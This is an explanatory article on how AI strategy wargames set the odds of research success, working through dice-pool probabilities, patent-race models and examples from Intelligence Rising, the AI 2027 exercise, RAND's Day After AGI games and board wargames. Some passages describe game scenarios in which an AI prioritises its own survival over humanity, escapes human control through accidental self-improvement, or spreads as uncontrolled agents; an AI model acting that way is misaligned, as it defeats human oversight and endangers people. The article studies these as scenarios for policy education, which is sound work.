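# Setting the odds of research success in AI strategy games

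## What a research roll is and what it means to calibrate one

In an AI strategy game, people take the roles of governments and AI companies and play out the development of advanced AI over several simulated years. The form comes from wargaming, which two Prussian officers gave its modern shape in the 1820s, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). In a typical session of Intelligence Rising, a long-running example, four teams play technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a session lasts four to five hours.

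Players take turns, each covering a stretch of simulated time. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe turns of one or two years. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes an exercise in which a thirty-minute round covers a few months. That exercise is built on AI 2027, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Teams bargain, make threats and sign agreements. A facilitator runs the game, works out what each action achieved and tells the players what the world now looks like.

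Designers of AI strategy games handle AI progress in different ways. In the AI 2027 exercise, AI abilities rise at the pace of the forecast. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* explains that in The Endgame, a game for about 40 players, a company can declare that it is releasing a new model, and only the facilitator can stop it. Other games use a research roll, a random draw that decides whether a player's research investment yields a capability gain in a given turn. The designer then needs some basis for setting the roll's odds of success.

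### One investment from start to finish

In a game with rules like those of Intelligence Rising, a technology company might have three units of "talent", meaning research staff. Its players study the technology tree, a chart of AI technologies in which earlier ones unlock later ones. According to the game's slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, each team must assign all its talent every turn, either to new basic technologies or to capabilities and products. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) adds that every team commits before learning what the others chose, and that a team may keep its research secret. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' choices together.

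The company puts its three units into a first-level language technology. It rolls one six-sided die per unit, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success. If one success is enough, the company fails only when all three dice fail. Each die has a two-in-three chance of failing, so the chance that all three fail is (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%. The company therefore has about a 70% chance of gaining the technology.

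If the roll succeeds, the company moves up one capability level, a defined step of AI ability, and new cards come into play. The sample cards in the slides include a general language model that adds one unit of talent and an automated propaganda capability that adds a point of "soft power", or influence. The extra talent gives the company a fourth die next turn, which raises its chance of another success to 80%. If all three dice fail, the company stays where it was, and a rival may have passed it.

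Small changes to the rule have a large effect on how fast technology advances in the game. If only a 6 counted, three dice would succeed 42% of the time, and a company that kept rolling three dice would wait 2.4 turns on average. If a 4 counted as well as a 5 or 6, the chance would be 88% and the average wait 1.1 turns. With two-year turns, the same technology would take nearly five years on average under the first rule and a little over two under the second. The slides state the threshold but give no reason for it.

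### Rules, judgement and argument

In wargaming, adjudication is the process of deciding what happens as a result of players' actions. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) recounts that early Prussian wargames used tables and dice for this, but by the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Both approaches are still used. In what the Ministry of Defence calls rigid adjudication, predetermined rules and data decide the results, while in free adjudication whoever is running the game decides them using professional judgement. In semi-rigid adjudication, the facilitator starts from the rule's result and may overrule it.

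Turnitsa (2016) writes in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* that a fixed system is fast and keeps out the referee's opinions, whereas free judgement can deal with actions the rules don't cover but takes more time and lets in bias. A fixed rule doesn't have to involve chance. In Turnitsa's example, a naval gun fires 100 rounds, each with a 25% chance of hitting, and a deterministic rule awards 25 hits. The research equivalent would be a project that finishes once a team has put enough resources into it.

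In a matrix game, a format Chris Engle invented, a player proposes an action and gives reasons why it should succeed, the other players give reasons why it should fail, and the umpire uses the arguments to set a probability of success. Then someone rolls the dice. A team playing a laboratory might point to its new chips and recent hires, a rival might reply that the whole approach has stalled, and the umpire might set the chance of success at 40%.

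A single game can mix these methods. Intelligence Rising applies a fixed rule to research and leaves open-ended policy actions, such as nationalising a company, largely to the facilitator. The choice matters for research odds because judgement adds variation beyond that of the dice. Epstein measured this variation using AI judges in place of human facilitators. The experiment took 378 player actions from nine games and held the die rolls fixed, so that only the target number could change. When the same judge ruled on the same actions again, 3 to 6% of outcomes changed if it was adjusting a rulebook number, and 14 to 16% changed if it was setting the number without one. Human facilitators may be more or less consistent than the AI judges.

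A fixed number would have changed no outcomes, but Epstein warns that a stable ruling can still be wrong. A fixed number also still requires judgement. *Adjudication*, a set of course notes from the Australian Defence Force, points out that strength ratings for military units move some judgement from the adjudicator to the game designer. Setting a threshold of 5 on a research die moves judgement to the designer in the same way.

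### Where odds come from and how to describe them

In his lecture *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, Tom Mouat, the head of the British military's wargaming school, lists several sources for odds. One is an individual's record, such as a marksman hitting the target more than 80% of the time. Trials and historical analysis supply figures for things like missile reliability. The experience of a force, from raw to elite, is a rougher guide. Personal judgement is always available, including the pooled judgement of a crowd. The US Navy had unusually good data between the world wars. According to the Ministry of Defence, it used live tests of the accuracy of air attacks to update the rules of the Naval War College's games.

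An AI breakthrough happens for the first time only once, so researchers can't measure its odds through repeated trials, as a navy can by attacking the same practice target fifty times. The odds for a research roll therefore have to come from looser comparisons, such as past projects or trends in computing, or from someone's judgement. Assessing how good those odds are requires a few terms.

Calibration is agreement between stated odds and observed frequencies. If a rule is well calibrated, about 30% of the things it gives a 30% chance happen. A single case is weak evidence of poor calibration. If a designer gives a technology a 10% chance and it arrives, the 10% may still have been right, but if ten out of twenty such technologies arrived, the odds were almost certainly much too low.

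A base rate is the share of relevant past cases in which an event happened. If 12 of 40 comparable research projects had met their goals, the base rate would be 30%, and a designer could start from there. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which projects are comparable. Making a routine improvement to an existing model and building the first system to outperform human scientists are both AI research projects, but one base rate is unlikely to suit both.

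A hazard is the chance that an advance arrives in the next period, given that it has not arrived yet. A research roll sets this chance directly. With a steady hazard of one in three per turn, the chance that the advance has arrived is 33% after one turn, 56% after two and 70% after three. If it still has not arrived by then, the chance for the fourth turn is again one in three. A hazard has to be stated with the length of its period, because one in three per year comes to 56% over a two-year turn. If a designer lengthens the turns but keeps the same dice, research in the simulated world slows down.

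There are also two different reasons to be unsure when an advance will come. The first is random variation, meaning the differences between outcomes that remain even for someone who knows the underlying odds exactly. A commuter who knows that buses come every ten minutes on average will still wait longer on some mornings than others because of traffic, but over a month the long and short waits roughly cancel. The second is uncertainty about the pace. A commuter who has just moved to a new town may have no idea whether the buses there come every five minutes or every thirty. This uncertainty does not cancel over a month, because the true interval applies every morning.

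Suppose a team in a game rolls once a turn for six turns, with a one-in-three chance of success each time. It will average two successes per game, though some games will produce none and others four. If the designer cannot tell whether the true chance is one in six or one in two, and gives both equal weight, the expected number of successes is still two. But a hundred games played with the true odds would average close to either one success or three. Replaying the designer's version a hundred times would show how much results vary by luck, but not which chance is right, because every replay uses the designer's estimate of one in three.

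### What the game is for

How accurate the odds need to be depends on the game's purpose. The Ministry of Defence separates games for education and training from analytical games, which test plans or inform real decisions. It says one game can do some of both, but quotes Francis McHugh's 1966 advice to pick one as the primary objective. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game, but also useful for exploring plausible futures.

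A teaching game can speed progress up on purpose. Avin and colleagues did so, and listed their "sped-up timeline" among the game's limitations. They doubted that they could run a realistic role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100, they wanted a more dramatic setting, and they thought that decision-makers would most need the practice if transformative change came within decades. They also told players about the bias in every debrief. This seems a reasonable bargain. Someone who has practised negotiating under time pressure has learned something even if the pressure comes later than it did in the game. (What counts as sped-up also dates quickly. One of their early games reached 2035 with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, just confirmed; AI 2027 has superhuman AI by the end of 2027.)

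The Ministry of Defence warns that games which overstate or understate the effect of some factor can lead to false lessons, and the speed of research is such a factor. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in most of their games, companies' progress outpaced governments' ability to plan for it and govern it. They also say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act proactively. The result is therefore partly a product of the rules, though it may well be true of the world too. Nobody can tell how much the rules contributed without looking at the game's research odds.

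The odds matter more when a game is used to compare policies. RAND, a policy research organisation, reports in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulated AGI crises to test strategies and inform policy. Suppose a game of this sort included a research roll, and its designers wanted to compare a quick export ban with an inspection treaty that takes three turns to negotiate. If the odds usually deliver AGI by the second turn, the treaty will nearly always lose, mainly because of those odds rather than its merits. The comparison can still be valid with the wrong odds if the same policy comes out ahead at every plausible pace of research, which designers can check by running the game at several speeds. If they choose a fast pace for drama, they must disclose it, because readers would otherwise mistake its effects for a finding about policy.

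Estimating how likely an outcome is leaves even less room for error, because any mistake in the hazard carries directly into the answer, so the odds have to be calibrated. The Ministry of Defence doubts that wargames suit this use at all. It says they can show that something is plausible but cannot establish that it is probable, and that a sponsor who needs a numerical output should probably use another tool.

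Anyone who writes a research roll must decide the average pace in simulated years per capability level, how strongly spending changes that pace, and how much chance matters. In a dice pool, where each unit of investment adds one die, quadrupling the investment quadruples the average number of successes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI development, assumes a much weaker link, in which quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace. The role given to chance determines whether two groups of players who made exactly the same decisions should reach advanced AI in nearly the same year or could end up a decade apart.

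## How existing AI games decide whether research succeeds

Among five AI strategy games whose workings are at least partly public, only Intelligence Rising uses dice to decide whether research succeeds. In the other four, a forecast, a formula, a written scenario or an AI judge determines how far the technology advances. Two of those four do use dice, but to decide the AI's goals or whether it escapes control.

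### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began without any research rules. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried out a first AI role-play in July 2017 with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. For the next two years, players were free to choose their own roles and actions. Avin and colleagues report that results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", and that facilitators sometimes also used a random number generator. In one Cambridge game, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU, and the facilitator decided how fast technology advanced. The players' instructions included odds only for their own behaviour, with about one action in ten meant to be something they thought had a 10% chance of being tried in reality.

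The designers added the technology tree, limited talent and research dice in a structured version that came out of a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019. Avin and colleagues explain that they limited talent to create competition and scarcity, which they hoped would push players towards more creative solutions. They give less explanation for the dice. In their later paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the die roll represents the role of "arbitrary factors" in events. That is a reason to include chance, but it doesn't help anyone choose between thresholds of 4 and 5.

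The slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, apply the threshold of 5 to actions in general, so a cyberattack, a publicity campaign and a research project appear to have the same chance of success per die. The slides don't specify how many successes a technology needs, which matters as much as the threshold. Requiring two successes instead of one would lower the chance with three dice from 70% to 26%. A facilitator could keep the same threshold and make AGI much harder to develop than an early language model by requiring more successes.

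The facilitator's full rules were not public when players of one online game published their accounts of it. When asked for them, the developers offered the introductory slides and explained that many rules were still in development and known only to them. There may also be no single set of odds to publish, since CSER's *Intelligence Rising* lists five versions of the game for different audiences, including an online role-play, a tabletop role-play and an educational board game.

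Research also moves faster when more people play, unless the facilitator compensates. Axios reports that organisers can add Google or another technology company when there are more players than usual, and each extra company brings its own research dice. If two companies each have a 50% chance of gaining a technology this turn, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them gets it. Adding a third company with the same odds raises that chance to 88%.

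Research also contributes to both ways of winning. A team wins if it safely develops AGI or "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a collection of specialised systems that together can do what an AGI could. It also wins if its military, cultural or cyber power, or its budget, stays three points ahead of the next highest score for a full turn. New products and capabilities add points to these scores. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if someone develops a transformative technology without enough safety measures.

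### How the dice shaped one game

The online game that players wrote up had teams for the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. China's player had played before and invested heavily in secret moves from the start. China rolled badly in the first two rounds, but the investment still brought recurring benefits, and China built a commanding lead in cyber power. Meanwhile, the United States negotiated the "Singapore Agreement", under which the four teams would stop most research on new capabilities and concentrate on safety. The agreement did not stop the companies that nobody was playing, because the facilitator moved them forward.

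Alphabet then broke the agreement. It had the most talent of any team, and it openly researched human-level decision-making, which unlocked the AGI card. One more successful roll would have given it AGI. China responded with a military strike on Alphabet's headquarters and a cyberattack on its servers. The attacks left Alphabet with one unit of talent, so under the published rule it had only one die to roll, and the roll failed.

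If the usual threshold applied, that last die had a one-in-three chance of success, compared with 70% for three dice. China's attack therefore lowered the odds of a breakthrough through the ordinary research rule, without a special ruling from the facilitator. Tying dice to staff is attractive because sabotage, poaching and recruitment all affect research automatically. But it also meant that a major outcome depended on one die, since a 5 or a 6 might have given Alphabet AGI in the middle of a war.

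The United States struck back with nuclear weapons, but China came out ahead and chose to pursue CAIS, spending years on safety checks before deploying it. A roll of a ten-sided die then determined that the system was safe. The published accounts don't give the number China needed, but earlier safety research seems to have improved the odds. One of the American players recalled that Alphabet had thought its own AGI reasonably likely to be safe because of the safety work already done in the game. With a single ten-sided die, a facilitator can set odds in steps of ten percentage points, compared with about 17 for a six-sided one. The safety roll mattered at least as much as any research roll, because everyone would have lost if it had failed.

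The facilitator's judgement also played a part. The facilitator wrote afterwards that dice should have decided whether Alphabet could keep its project secret, but that the move had come as a surprise. When the United States offered to submit to China to prevent a catastrophe, the facilitator gave the attempt a very low chance, and it failed. Much of the story in this game depended on odds that the players never saw, though one game can't show how often that happens.

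### A pace that was meant to be too fast

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they made AI progress faster in the game than in their own median estimates, so that players would come away thinking AI might advance sooner than they had expected. In a footnote, they add that fast progress also kept the geopolitical situation relatively familiar.

The designers did not intend to persuade players that this pace was accurate, but they now write that, "to our chagrin", it proved "surprisingly more accurate". In the same paper, they call the game's mechanics and technology tree a surprisingly reasonable approximation of AI progress through to 2024.

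This claim has some merit. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that AI experts and professional forecasters had underestimated progress in AI capabilities, so a designer who deliberately assumed faster progress than the usual guesses would have moved in the right direction. The designers had also expected the game to be too fast, so they were not defending a forecast. But the claim is a retrospective impression from a structured discussion among the game's three senior facilitators. They published no score, no list comparing when each technology arrived in the game and in the world, and no threshold for how large an error would count as a miss, all of which a proper historical test would need.

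Even a perfect record of dates would be weak evidence about the odds, because history happened only once. Suppose a technology arrived in the real world during the period covered by the game's second turn. A rule with a 30% chance of success per turn produces that result 21% of the time, since the first roll must fail and the second succeed (0.7 × 0.3). A rule with a 70% chance also produces it 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). The arrival date is therefore no reason to prefer either rule, although research is more than twice as fast on average under the second. Dates for several technologies would be more informative, provided they didn't all depend on the same surge in investment.

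The comparison also stops in 2024, before AGI, so it couldn't test the odds on the most important rolls in the game. The pace of a game depends on the number of teams, the supply of talent, the players' choices and the facilitator's decisions about other companies, so 5 may have been the wrong threshold even if the overall pace was right.

The designers say their game matched real AI development poorly in some ways. It follows large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft and includes start-ups only as outside shocks, but they think small start-ups led the development of the most innovative AI technologies. They had also modelled a boom in AI products, but not specifically the arrival of ChatGPT. A game can have the right capabilities arrive at about the right time and still mislead players about who will build them.

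The facilitators could still strengthen their claim. They ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. If they recorded the turn in which each technology arrived, they could publish the range of dates and show where the real dates fall within it.

### Dice for the AI's goals

In the AI Futures Project's exercise based on its AI 2027 forecast, the pace of research is fixed and dice determine the AI's goals. Adler, who played the AI, rolled at the start and got a character that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. In another session, the AI's player drew goals from a mixture that included aligned ones, misaligned ones and combinations of the two.

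Adler explains that the game uses chance here because the AI 2027 team, like many AI researchers, believes nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful ones might or might not share human values. But Adler doesn't give the odds of each outcome. Like Intelligence Rising, the game has a published reason for using dice but none for the odds it sets.

The pace is much more fully justified, because it comes from a published forecast whose arguments anyone can examine. But every session uses the same schedule, so any error in the forecast affects them all. Players can still change what happens. In one session the US government led an international pause and the humans won easily. In another, missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power.

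In games with a fixed research schedule, the starting date affects the result much as the odds of research success do in other games. One session began about nine months before superintelligence, with a Chinese government that took the danger seriously and wanted to stop it. The AIs won easily. China had little to offer the United States, which had far more computing power, but participants also noted that China had very little time to act. Starting the session two years earlier would give China's negotiators more turns and might well change the result.

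### Dice for accidents

In the AI Launch Game, players run companies or academic groups, each with a program that can improve other programs, including itself. This program has Power and Safety scores, both starting at 101. (Companies also have a program that earns them market share.) Each turn, nominally a year, a player picks one score to improve. The new score is the old one multiplied by Power and divided by 100, rounded up to three significant figures. If a player always picks Power, it rises from 101 to 103, then 107, 115 and 133. It reaches 986 after seven turns and nearly 9 billion after ten.

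Research in this game always succeeds, and by a known amount. Players instead risk an accidental launch, in which the program starts improving itself without human control. They roll a six-sided die every turn to see whether this happens, and the danger depends on the number of digits in the Power score. A player who always picks Power faces no risk up to a score of 986. The chance of an accident is then one in six at 9,730 and one in two at 947,000, and an accident is certain at 9 billion. 42% of such players would get past the first two dangerous rolls. When a program takes over the world, another die roll determines whether humanity will regret it, and a higher Safety score makes regret less likely.

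These rules strongly affect when players work on safety. A turn spent on Safety multiplies that score by 1.77 when Power is 177, but by about 97 when Power is 9,730. Players therefore gain much more by delaying safety work until the program is close to dangerous. The game's designer reported that academic players had no motive to invest in safety until just before Power reached risky levels. This delay follows directly from the growth formula, though someone who knew only how people had played might mistake it for a finding about research institutions.

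The designer gives no evidence for the formula and doesn't present it as a forecast. The designer calls the one-year turn "arbitrary" and invites players to try other growth curves and see how their best strategies change. That seems sensible, since nobody can justify a particular formula.

### Games without dice

RAND's Day After AGI exercises include neither research nor dice. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour run, participants play senior US officials advising the president. They first learn of a huge cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they find out that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. The scenario's designers decided in advance that AI can do this, so the participants' decisions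 don't affect it.

The exercises are set 12 to 18 months in the future. Smith and colleagues chose this period because AI was improving quickly and they wanted to explore what a near-term crisis might look like. They also tell participants to assume that technology and geopolitics have otherwise changed little. Rapid progress is a good reason to rehearse a near-term crisis even without an estimate of how likely one is, because the exercises are meant to find out what information, capabilities and plans officials would want. Giving every group nearly the same crisis makes their discussions easier to compare, but it means the exercises can't show whether a policy would have slowed the technology down.

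Contrary Research advertises *Contrary Sim*, its game for five teams, with the line "There are no dice. No luck." Each round, teams type in up to three actions, such as spending $15 billion on a domestic chip factory, and an AI game master decides what happens. The six rounds cover mid-2026 to mid-2028. The game starts from a timeline inspired by AI 2027, in which AGI is publicly declared in mid-2027, but the teams' actions can change it.

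A game without dice can still depend on luck. Epstein's AI judges changed about 15% of outcomes when they ruled again without a number from the rulebook. The game master in Contrary Sim might likewise approve a chip factory in one session and let it fail in the next. If so, players would face odds that nobody chose and that they couldn't work out, whereas everyone at the table can see the odds of a die roll.

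| Game | What drives AI progress | What dice or random draws decide | Published reason for the pace or odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Talent that teams assign to research | Research, other actions, and the safety of an advanced system in one reported game | Pace: faster than the designers' median estimates, to surprise players and keep geopolitics familiar. Threshold of 5: none |
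| AI Futures Project exercise | The AI 2027 schedule, which players can disrupt | The AI's goals | Pace: the AI 2027 forecast. Odds of each goal: none |
| AI Launch Game | A growth formula and players' choice of what to improve | Accidental launch, and whether humanity regrets the outcome | None; the designer invites players to vary the growth curve |
| RAND's Day After AGI exercises | A written scenario | Nothing | Rapid AI progress makes a crisis 12 to 18 months ahead worth exploring |
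| Contrary Sim | Teams' written actions, as an AI game master judges them | Nothing, though the AI's rulings may vary | Starting timeline: inspired by AI 2027. Individual rulings: none |

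## Turning spending into a chance of success

A research rule based on the dice of Intelligence Rising serves as a running example. Each turn, a lab rolls one six-sided die for each unit of research, whether the unit stands for staff, money or computing power, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success. Avin and colleagues describe the one-die-per-unit rule, and the threshold comes from *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. To complete the rule, the example assumes that a turn lasts six months and that one success raises the lab by one capability level, while further successes in the same turn have no effect.

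### The dice-pool formula

The earlier calculation for three dice extends to any number. If each of n dice succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the example p is one in three, which gives these results:

| Dice | Chance of gaining the level in one turn | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 18 months |
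| 2 | 56% | 10.8 months |
| 3 | 70% | 8.5 months |
| 4 | 80% | 7.5 months |
| 5 | 87% | 6.9 months |
| 6 | 91% | 6.6 months |

A lab gains at most one level per six-month turn, however many dice it rolls, so eight capability levels take at least four years. A designer who wants a lab to be able to gain several levels in one year needs shorter turns or a rule that lets extra successes count.

Each die multiplies the lab's chance of failure by two-thirds, no matter when the lab rolls it or how many other dice it rolls at the same time. The hazard per die is therefore constant, meaning that earlier failures don't change a die's chance of success.

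### The same rule in economics

Economists have used this rule since the 1970s to study patent races, in which firms compete to make a discovery first. In the model that Loury (1979) set out in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a firm that spends x makes the discovery by time t with probability

P = 1 − exp(−h(x)t)

Here exp is the exponential function and h(x) is the hazard rate that the spending buys. It measures the hazard from moment to moment, so it doesn't depend on the length of a game's turns. One die in the running example has a rate of 0.405 per six-month turn (the negative of the natural logarithm of 2/3), and n dice have a rate of 0.405n. Using that rate for h(x) and one turn for t reproduces every percentage in the table.

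In Loury's model, the hazard rates of rival firms add up, and each firm's chance of being first equals its share of the total. A lab with four dice would therefore beat a lab with one die to the next level 80% of the time, ignoring ties.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, kept the hazard but changed when firms pay for it. Loury's firms pay once, at the start, while Lee and Wilde's also pay a running cost until somebody succeeds. This reverses one of the main results. With more rivals, each firm spends less on research in Loury's model but more in Lee and Wilde's. A game designer makes the same choice when deciding whether players pay for a research die once or every turn. Players may not behave like profit-maximising firms, but the payment rule could still affect how hard they race, even with the same odds on every die.

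### When extra spending buys less

The table doesn't build in diminishing returns to spending. Six dice produce six times as many successes as one die, on average, and doubling the spending always doubles the hazard rate. The second die adds 22 percentage points to the chance of success and the sixth adds only 4 because a lab can't use more than one success per turn.

That is a strong assumption about research, and patent-race models don't require it. Loury allows the hazard rate to rise faster than spending at first, but has it rise more slowly once spending is high enough. A simple way to add diminishing returns is to let the hazard rate grow as spending raised to a power λ:

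h(x) = h₁x^λ, which gives P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n^λ)

Here h₁ is the hazard rate of one unit. If λ is 1, this is the ordinary dice pool. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the spending only doubles the hazard rate, so four units have a 56% chance of success, the same as two ordinary dice, instead of 80%. Six units have a 63% chance instead of 91%. A lab that outspends its rival four to one would then reach the next level first 67% of the time, down from 80%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a λ of 0.5 for computing power, though the evidence from past research on the size of λ is uneven.

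Players can't roll 1.4 dice, but a facilitator can get the same effect by charging more for each extra die. If the first die costs one unit, the second three and the third five, then one, two and three dice cost a total of one, four and nine units, which matches a λ of 0.5 exactly. A World at War, a board game about the Second World War, raises its prices for production less steeply. In GMT Games' *Research & Diplomacy Tables* (2018), successive increases in shipbuilding within a year cost 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. Four increases therefore cost seven times as much as one, equivalent to a λ of about 0.7.

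Returns diminish much faster in the computer game Aurora. According to *Research Time Calculator* (2026), a fan-made tool that takes its formula from the players' wiki, each extra laboratory on a project contributes half as much as the one before. Two laboratories therefore do the work of one and a half, and adding more can never bring the total above two. Under that formula, a lab in the running example could never raise its chance above 56%, even with a hundred units. This would suit a project that only a few people can work on at once, but it would make a game about massive investment in AI rather pointless.

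### Changing the length of a turn

Suppose the designer of the running example switches from six-month turns to three-month turns. A lab with three dice had a 70% chance of gaining a level in six months. To keep that chance, the two shorter turns must both fail with a probability of 8/27, so each must fail with a probability of √(8/27), or 54%, and succeed with a probability of 46%. Halving the original chance to 35% per turn would give only a 58% chance of success over six months.

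If a turn becomes k times as long, a chance of success P per turn becomes 1 − (1 − P)^k. For a single die, halving the turn lowers the chance from 33% to 18%, so counting only a 6 as a success (17%) comes close. If players pay for dice every turn, the price must also halve, or a year of research will cost twice as much.

This conversion preserves the chance of gaining a level within six months but shortens the average wait. At 46% per three-month turn, the wait falls from 8.5 months to 6.6, because a lab that succeeds early can start on the next level without waiting for the half-year to end. The supposedly wrong figure of 35% would keep the average at 8.5 months. A designer should use 46% if they began with a claim about what can happen in six months, and 35% if they began with an average time per level, though fewer labs will then succeed in the first half-year.

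### One lab or two

If one lab rolls six dice, it has a 91% chance of reaching the next level this turn. If two labs roll three dice each, the chance that at least one succeeds is also 91%, because all six dice must still fail for both labs to fail. Splitting the field's research between rivals therefore doesn't change its pace, and there is no penalty for duplicated work.

Real labs may well try the same ideas and hit the same dead ends. If two labs ran identical projects, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance that either succeeded would be 70%, the same as for one lab alone. The dice pool assumes the opposite extreme, that labs' efforts are completely independent. Loury makes the same assumption. In his model, firms waste money by duplicating effort, because each ignores the losses its spending causes its rivals, but adding firms always makes the expected discovery date earlier.

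Duplication does slow the field once one lab has pulled ahead. If the second lab must still roll for a level that the first already has, only the leader's three dice can produce a level new to the field, and the chance of that falls to 70% per turn. Whether labs publish their results therefore affects how fast the field advances, though players may not notice this from the odds for a single roll.

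Adding diminishing returns can make the problem worse. If λ is 0.5 and the designer applies it to each lab separately, one lab with six units has a 63% chance of success, but two labs with three units each have a combined chance of 75%. Merging labs would then slow the field down, and splitting them would speed it up, which could decide the result of a game about whether governments should pool research in a joint project. The designer can avoid this by applying λ to the field's total spending and dividing the resulting hazard among the labs in proportion to what each spent. Six units then give a 63% chance however many labs share them.

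### Rules that remember past work

Other games give players some credit for earlier research. One is Axis & Allies, a board game about the Second World War. Wizards of the Coast's *AA Anniversary Rulebook* includes research as an optional phase at the start of each turn. A player buys researchers for 5 units of the game's money each and rolls one die per researcher, needing at least one 6 to succeed. After a failure, the player keeps all the researchers and rolls again next turn. After a success, the player discards them all, picks one of two charts and rolls for one of its six technologies.

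In earlier editions, according to the fact sheet *AA50*, each payment of 5 bought only one roll, so a breakthrough cost 30 on average. In the Anniversary edition, a player can buy one researcher for 5 and wait an average of six turns for a breakthrough. The older rule resembles the running cost in Lee and Wilde's model, and the newer one resembles the single payment in Loury's.

Keeping researchers reasonably represents a lab whose staff stay after a bad year, although these staff need no further pay and all leave after a breakthrough. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a successful project can bring in more talent. The Anniversary rule also makes early hiring a bargain and late hiring nearly worthless, since a researcher bought on the last turn rolls only once. Because chance picks the technology, a team in an AI game that wanted better safety tools might get a cyberweapon instead. This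 captures the surprises of research but removes one of the main decisions players make in such a game.

When a later edition seemed to make players lose their dice after a failed roll again, one participant in the discussion *Are Tech Dice back to only one roll per 5 IPCs spent?* argued that players should keep them because this encourages more investment in technology. In *FAQ and questions*, the designer of a set of house rules wanted research to feel like a risky investment rather than "a naked gamble", and raised the chance of success from one in six to one in four. Published explanations of research odds are rare, but this one compares the new odds with the old game's, not with any record of wartime research.

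Strategic Command, a series of computer wargames, accumulates research progress instead of research staff. In its First World War campaigns, according to Bill101's *How the Research System Works* (2013), each unit of investment in a first-level technology adds 3 to 9 percentage points of progress per turn, and the level arrives automatically at 100%. Once progress reaches 30%, each unit also gives a fixed 6% chance per turn of an early breakthrough. With one unit and average progress, a project takes 17 turns to reach 100%, but about half of projects finish sooner through a breakthrough. Higher levels take longer, and a unit adds only about 2 points per turn towards the fifth. A side gets a bonus if its opponent is already at a higher level, which represents spying and captured equipment.

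This rule fits research that builds on intermediate results, and the bonus reflects how knowledge leaks to rivals. But without the early breakthroughs, the random steps would largely average out, and the technology would nearly always arrive between turns 14 and 20. A team that could see it was 90% done would know almost exactly when to break a treaty. The rule also needs a lot of record-keeping, which is easier for a computer than for a facilitator with four teams waiting.

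A third approach requires a minimum investment before success becomes possible. In the space strategy game Master of Orion, according to the manual quoted in *Got a question on MOO1*, a player must first pay a technology's base cost. After that, every further 2% of the base cost adds one percentage point to the chance of a breakthrough each turn. With a base cost of 100 and spending of 10 per turn, a breakthrough is impossible for the first ten turns. The chance then rises by five points per turn, reaching 25% when total spending reaches 150. The cumulative chance of a breakthrough by then is 56%. However, the manual may not match what the software does. A player who tracked actual results estimated that each point of chance takes 4% of the base cost, which would lower the 56% to 33%.

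A minimum makes sense for projects with a large entry cost, such as an AI model that needs a new data centre before training can start. A minimum can also apply to each attempt separately, as in *Twilight Struggle*, a board game about the Cold War, where a player must discard a card of high enough value before rolling to advance in the space race. The drawback of a minimum on total spending is that players have no chance of success until they reach it. A session of Intelligence Rising has four to six rounds, so two rounds below the minimum would take up a third to a half of the game. Rivals who know the minimum also know when they are safe, and a small team may never reach it.

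Graded results let a roll produce more than success or failure. In A World at War, a low roll in general research has no effect, middling rolls earn bonuses of +1 to +6, and only an 8 or higher is a breakthrough. A result of 1 to 3 cancels a jet programme, and in nuclear research it causes a reactor meltdown that forces the player to abandon the project. The game also limits crash programmes by letting players put only one research point into a high-technology project in its first year, two in the second and so on. The first plutonium bomb used without a test explodes only on a 6, though the odds improve with time and with each failed detonation.

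These tables come closer to real research than the other rules, because a failed attempt can teach something and spending more can't always save time. But each row adds a number that the designer has to justify. Bonuses also speed research up unless the designer raises the threshold. Suppose a lab in the running example rolls one die per turn and still succeeds on a total of 5 or more, but a total of 3 or 4 now adds 1 to all its later rolls for that level. The average wait falls from 3 turns to 2.4, though the chance on the first roll is still one in three.

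Cards can also replace dice. A deck of six cards with two successes gives the same one-in-three chance on the first draw. If players don't return failed cards to the deck, the chance rises to 40% on the second draw and 50% on the third. This resembles a search through a short list of ideas, in which ruling out one makes the others more likely to work. If several labs share the deck, each learns from its rivals' failures, as it might from published research. The weakness is that players who count cards know after four failures that the next draw will succeed, and no real lab can be that certain.

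Chance can also determine which technologies are available. One player in the Master of Orion discussion says each technology has a 50% chance of appearing on a species' research list, or 75% for the Psilons, who excel at research. This makes each game different, but it could leave a team in an AI game with no way to get the technology its strategy depends on.

The rules differ most clearly in the chance they give a project that has not yet succeeded:

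| Rule and investment | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, one die | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Axis & Allies Anniversary, one new researcher each turn | 17% | 31% | 42% | 52% | 60% |
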